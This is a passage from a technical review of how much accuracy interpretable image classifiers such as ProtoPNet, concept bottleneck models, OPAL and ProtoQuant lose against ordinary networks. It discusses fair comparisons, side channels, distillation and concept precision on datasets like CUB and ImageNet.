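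A single pixel in a photograph means little, so a network must first construct meaningful features, and this step is opaque. For computer vision, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy. ProtoPNet, which Rudin co-developed, lost up to 4.9 points of accuracy on full CUB photographs, though some later part-based models lost less.

The argument about improving the data carries over better. Rudin cites a network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicates the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. Removing such a shortcut may lower accuracy on test images that contain it but raise accuracy at another hospital, so lower test accuracy does not always mean lower accuracy in practice. But Rudin's claim that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem is too strong. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, ProtoPNet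 learned to use compression traces, and its explanations did not reveal this.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Under a weaker proposal, organisations that introduce opaque models would have to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. Both proposals require a fair way to compare the accuracy of opaque and interpretable models.

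### What a readable layer can discard

The opposing case is that a readable layer discards useful information. If two equally common species share every concept on a model's list, a classifier that receives only correct concept values cannot exceed 50% accuracy on them, even if the photographs clearly show a difference. Debot and Marra (2025), like Espinosa Zarlenga, argue in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that a complete list is often infeasible, which makes some loss inevitable.

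A simple final classifier can lose accuracy even with a complete list of concepts. Debot and Marra give the example of a class that requires exactly one of two concepts. Suppose a bird belongs to a species if it has a black head or a yellow belly, but not both. The score w₁·head + w₂·belly + b must then be positive for either feature alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. It must not be positive when both are absent, so b ≤ 0. Adding the first two conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0, so the score is also positive when both are present, and no weighted sum can represent this rule.

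The loss also depends on how short the explanation has to be. For rule-based models, Rudin proposes minimising

share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where λ is the error one would accept to make the model one unit smaller. The same idea can be applied to Janusz and colleagues' results for ProtoQuant on CUB. Its accuracy is 67.2% with 10 visual words per class, 77.5% with 20, 82.8% with 30 and 85.1% with 50. If each word must be worth one percentage point, the best of the tested sizes is 20 words. If it need only be worth a tenth of a point, the best is 50. Further training after the pruning changes the balance, with 8 words per class reaching 84.8%.

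Despite these limits, a readable model may be no less accurate in practice. When training data is scarce, a constraint can keep a model from learning accidental patterns. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, for example, were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network at grading arthritis.

### What makes a comparison fair?

A fair comparison changes only what makes the model interpretable, so both models should have the same backbone (the layers that compute the features) and the same pretraining. In a table of part-based models in *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), ProtoPNet's 79.2% accuracy on CUB is 5.0 points below that of an ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny. But this ProtoPNet uses a ResNet-34, and it was only 3.1 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-34. In the same table, ProtoPool is 1.3 points above the ConvNeXt, but its backbone had the advantage of being pretrained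 on plant and animal photographs.

A concept bottleneck's accuracy also depends on where its concept scores come from. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained bottlenecks on ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using scores from several models that match images with text. With the same ResNet-50 features, the bottleneck was 1.2 points less accurate than an ordinary linear classifier with scores from SigLIP, and 5.7 points less accurate with scores from SAIL.

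Comparing models on differently cropped photographs can hide or exaggerate a loss of accuracy. With a DenseNet-161 backbone, ProtoPNet is 2.1 points less accurate than an ordinary network on cropped CUB photographs and 4.6 points less accurate on full ones. Comparing ProtoPNet on cropped photographs with the ordinary network on full ones would show a gain of 0.1 points, while comparing ProtoPNet on full photographs with the ordinary network on cropped ones would show a loss of 6.8. Carmichael and colleagues list ST-ProtoPNet, a later related model, at 86.1% on cropped photographs and 80.6% on full ones with the same backbone.

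Researchers also need a validation set separate from the test set to choose settings and decide when to stop training. ProtoPNet's original code lacked one. Carretero and colleagues set aside 20% of the training images where a dataset has no official validation set. Janusz and colleagues report accuracy on validation images and also select the version with the highest validation accuracy, which may make their figures slightly too high. Small differences in accuracy mean little, because an accuracy of 80% on CUB's 5,794 test images has a standard error of about 0.5 points.

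An ensemble also needs another ensemble as its baseline, because combining models usually raises accuracy.

Unequal tuning is harder to spot. OPAL and ProtoQuant both report results with a ConvNeXt-Tiny, compared with an ordinary version of the same network.

| Dataset | Ordinary network in the OPAL paper | OPAL | Ordinary network in the ProtoQuant paper | ProtoQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 84.2% | 85.6% | 88.4% | 87.6% |
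| Stanford Cars | 87.8% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 92.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 85.3% | 86.9% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| Oxford Flowers | 95.6% | 96.1% | 97.1% | 97.0% |

ProtoQuant is more accurate than OPAL on all four datasets, even though OPAL improves on its paper's ordinary network on all four and ProtoQuant falls below its own on three. The gap between the two papers' ordinary networks is even wider with a ResNet-50, which scores 72.6% on CUB in the OPAL paper and 84.5% in the ProtoQuant paper. OPAL scores 80.8% with that backbone, which is 8.2 points above the OPAL paper's ResNet-50 but 3.7 points below the ProtoQuant paper's.

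Neither figure isolates the accuracy lost to interpretability, because the two groups prepared and trained their models differently. Carretero and colleagues used one learning rate for every network, which may have suited OPAL better than the ordinary networks. Their largest ordinary ConvNeXt scored 82.1% on CUB, lower than the smallest one, which also suggests poor tuning.

### Letting information bypass the concepts

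Adding a side channel can regain accuracy by giving the final classifier numbers that don't correspond to named concepts, alongside the concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid uses this approach.

Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by running it in two modes. In the default mode, the probability of label y for image x is

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) · p(z|x) · p(y|c, z),

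summed over all possible values of the concepts c and the side channel z. The bottleneck mode replaces p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that does not depend on the image, such as its average over the training images. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of N images on which both modes give the same label:

SIS = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[yᵢ = ȳᵢ],

where yᵢ and ȳᵢ are the labels from the two modes, and 1[…] is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The score is therefore the fidelity of the concepts-only mode to the full model.

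Like other agreement rates, SIS needs a baseline. If a model labels 80% of faces "young", a concepts-only mode that always outputs "young" scores 80%. The estimate is also less precise than Debot and Marra suggest. For a score of 60% on 1,000 images, they give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

The tests covered five designs on two tasks. One task uses CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs whose labelled attributes are not sufficient for the task. The other is adding two handwritten digits, for which the concepts are sufficient. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when they could have added the digits without the side channel.

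Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the two modes. With this penalty, designs whose final classifier is a neural network could add the digits accurately while barely using the side channel. Designs with simpler final classifiers were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. A classifier that is easier to interpret may therefore need more information from the side channel, which people can't interpret.

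On CelebA, the penalty lowered one linear model's best accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. It also shifted the model's largest weights for "young" from unnamed numbers towards concepts such as "gray hair".

SIS cannot detect information hidden in the concept scores themselves. An ordinary bottleneck has no side channel, so its SIS would be 100% however much information its concept scores leak. In their audit of CUB models, Saralajew and colleagues found that such leakage can be substantial.

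### Learning from an opaque teacher

Tapli and colleagues try to regain accuracy without a side channel. They first address bottlenecks whose concept scores are weighted sums of the features. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that a linear classifier can decode these scores whatever the concepts are called. Such models exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

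Adding a non-linear step between the features and the concept scores made accuracy depend more on the concepts. On ImageNet100, accuracy fell by roughly 25 percentage points when random strings replaced relevant concepts. It was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the step reduces but does not remove the model's ability to classify images without relevant concepts.

The non-linear step also lowers accuracy when the concepts are relevant. To compensate, Tapli and colleagues train the final classifier to match both the true labels and the output probabilities of an opaque teacher, a linear classifier trained directly on the backbone's features.

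| Dataset | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with a teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100 | 82.27% | 85.47% | 91.30% |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 33.64% | 35.44% | 47.33% |

Training with the teacher closes about a third of the accuracy gap on ImageNet100 and an eighth on Places365. The classifier still uses only a weighted sum of the concept scores. But training with the teacher may also make it easier for the classifier to use class information that has leaked into those scores. Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models need further tests for leakage. They report only accuracy, not how often the bottleneck and its teacher agree.

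### Accurate labels from incorrect concepts

A model can also gain accuracy by using concepts that are not in the picture. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, study bottlenecks that switch on only a few concepts for each image. They combine three measures: sparsity S, the share of concepts that are off; precision P, the share of active concepts that the annotations confirm; and species accuracy A. Clarity is their harmonic mean,

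Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A),

so one low value pulls down the whole score. The table shows results for CUB with a large CLIP vision transformer. The concept scores came either from CLIP's comparison of images with text or from a predictor trained on CUB's attribute labels. The methods L1, L0 and Bernoulli are three ways to learn which concepts to switch on.

| Concept scores and method | Accuracy | Active concepts, of 312 | Precision | Clarity |
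|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, L1 | 68.8% | 8 | 17.5% | 0.37 |
| CLIP, L0 | 83.2% | 51 | 15.3% | 0.33 |
| CLIP, Bernoulli | 76.4% | 14 | 18.2% | 0.38 |
| Trained predictor, L1 | 77.3% | 18 | 47.4% | 0.67 |
| Trained predictor, L0 | 80.0% | 49 | 33.9% | 0.56 |
| Trained predictor, Bernoulli | 77.5% | 11 | 53.8% | 0.72 |

The most accurate model also has the lowest concept precision, 15.3%. This is only a little better than chance, which is about 10% judging by the two example birds in Panousis and Marcos, which have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes. Across both datasets and two sizes of CLIP, the most accurate method had the lowest precision in six of eight comparisons. The exceptions were the trained predictors on SUN, a dataset of scenes. These effects may differ in size for convolutional networks.

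An explanation can be faithful even when its precision is low. If the model computed its label from a score called "red bill", an explanation that cites "red bill" correctly describes the computation, even if the bird's bill is black. But the reader learns something false about the bird, and the name gives little idea of what the score responds to. Precision also doesn't account for concepts the model missed, and some correct concepts may count as errors because CUB's attribute labels are noisy.

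Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people the active concepts for images and asked whether the model had classified each image correctly. Average trust in each method correlated at 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone, so precision may explain most of the correlation with Clarity. Trust tended to be lower for the more accurate methods.

### Beyond birds and cars

OPAL and ProtoQuant extend part-based models to more varied images. OPAL simplifies training by fixing the prototypes in advance. Each class has five channels of its own. As in PIP-Net, the channels compete through a softmax at each image location, and each keeps its highest value. The network scales the resulting list of values, z, to length 1 and computes the logit for class c as

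−‖z − a_c‖, where a_c = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅)/√5.

Here e₁ to e₅ are unit vectors along the class's five channels. Because z and a_c both have length 1, ‖z − a_c‖² = 2 − 2·(z · a_c), so the predicted class is the one whose five values have the largest sum. Training uses only the ordinary classification loss.

With a ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL gained 1.8 points on cat and dog breeds, 0.3 on Caltech-101, 2.8 on textures and 2.3 on the scenes in SUN. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 76.1%. The ordinary network's 76.7% again looks weak, since the older ResNet-50 in the ProtoQuant paper reaches 80.85%.

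One of the OPAL paper's own experiments gives a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost. Carretero and colleagues kept the fixed class vectors a_c but removed the softmax and averaged each channel over the image, so that no channel was tied to a particular part. Across five datasets, full OPAL's accuracy ranged from 0.3 points below this version's to 1.1 points above it, and was 0.3 points higher on average. Localising the parts therefore causes almost no loss of accuracy, and most of OPAL's advantage over the ordinary network comes from the fixed class vectors.

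The parts are still imperfect explanations. Only about half of OPAL's prototypes passed the consistency test on CUB. OPAL also locates its patches by rescaling feature-map positions to the image's size, a practice that Carmichael and colleagues criticise.

ProtoQuant's ImageNet results can be compared with stronger ordinary networks. It lost 3.0 points with a ResNet-50, 1.3 with a ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with a vision transformer. Janusz and colleagues had adapted that transformer to average its patch features, and the loss is 0.9 points compared with the original version. InfoDisent, another part-based model that leaves the backbone unchanged, lost 13 points with the ResNet-50 but only 1.3 with the ConvNeXt-Large. The loss on ImageNet can thus be small with a strong backbone, at least when the explanation can use a large vocabulary. Janusz and colleagues suggest about ten codebook entries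 per class, which would mean about 10,000 for ImageNet.

### Reported costs side by side

The table gives one result for each kind of model. "Not applicable" means that the model has no separate base network to match.

| Model | Dataset and backbone | Ordinary network | Readable model | Change in points | Fidelity measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMEtree | ImageNet, Inception v3 | stays in use | explains it locally | 0 | yes, on masked images |
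| Tan and colleagues' exact rewriting | ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 0 | exact by design |
| NeSyFOLD | 43 traffic signs, VGG16 | 98% | 75% | −23 | yes, 75% |
| Learnable Visual Words | Food-101, ResNet-34 | 81.6% | 76.3% | −5.3 | no |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% | −3.0 | no |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck (PCBM) | CUB, ResNet-101 | 88% | 76% | −12 | no |
| Bottleneck with a teacher | ImageNet100, ResNet-50 | 91.3% | 85.5% | −5.8 | no |
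| Joint concept bottleneck | CUB, Inception-v3 | 82.5% | 80.1% | −2.4 | not applicable |
| ProtoPNet | full CUB photographs, ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | −3.6 | not applicable |
| OPAL | ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 76.7% | 76.1% | −0.6 | not applicable |

The rows are not directly comparable. LIMEtree and the exact rewriting show no loss because the original network still makes the predictions. NeSyFOLD, Learnable Visual Words and the bottleneck with a teacher were each tested on a dataset that no other row uses. The three models tested on CUB have different backbones, and the joint bottleneck also learned from concept labels that ProtoPNet did not have. ProtoQuant and OPAL were both tested on ImageNet but differ in backbone and training.
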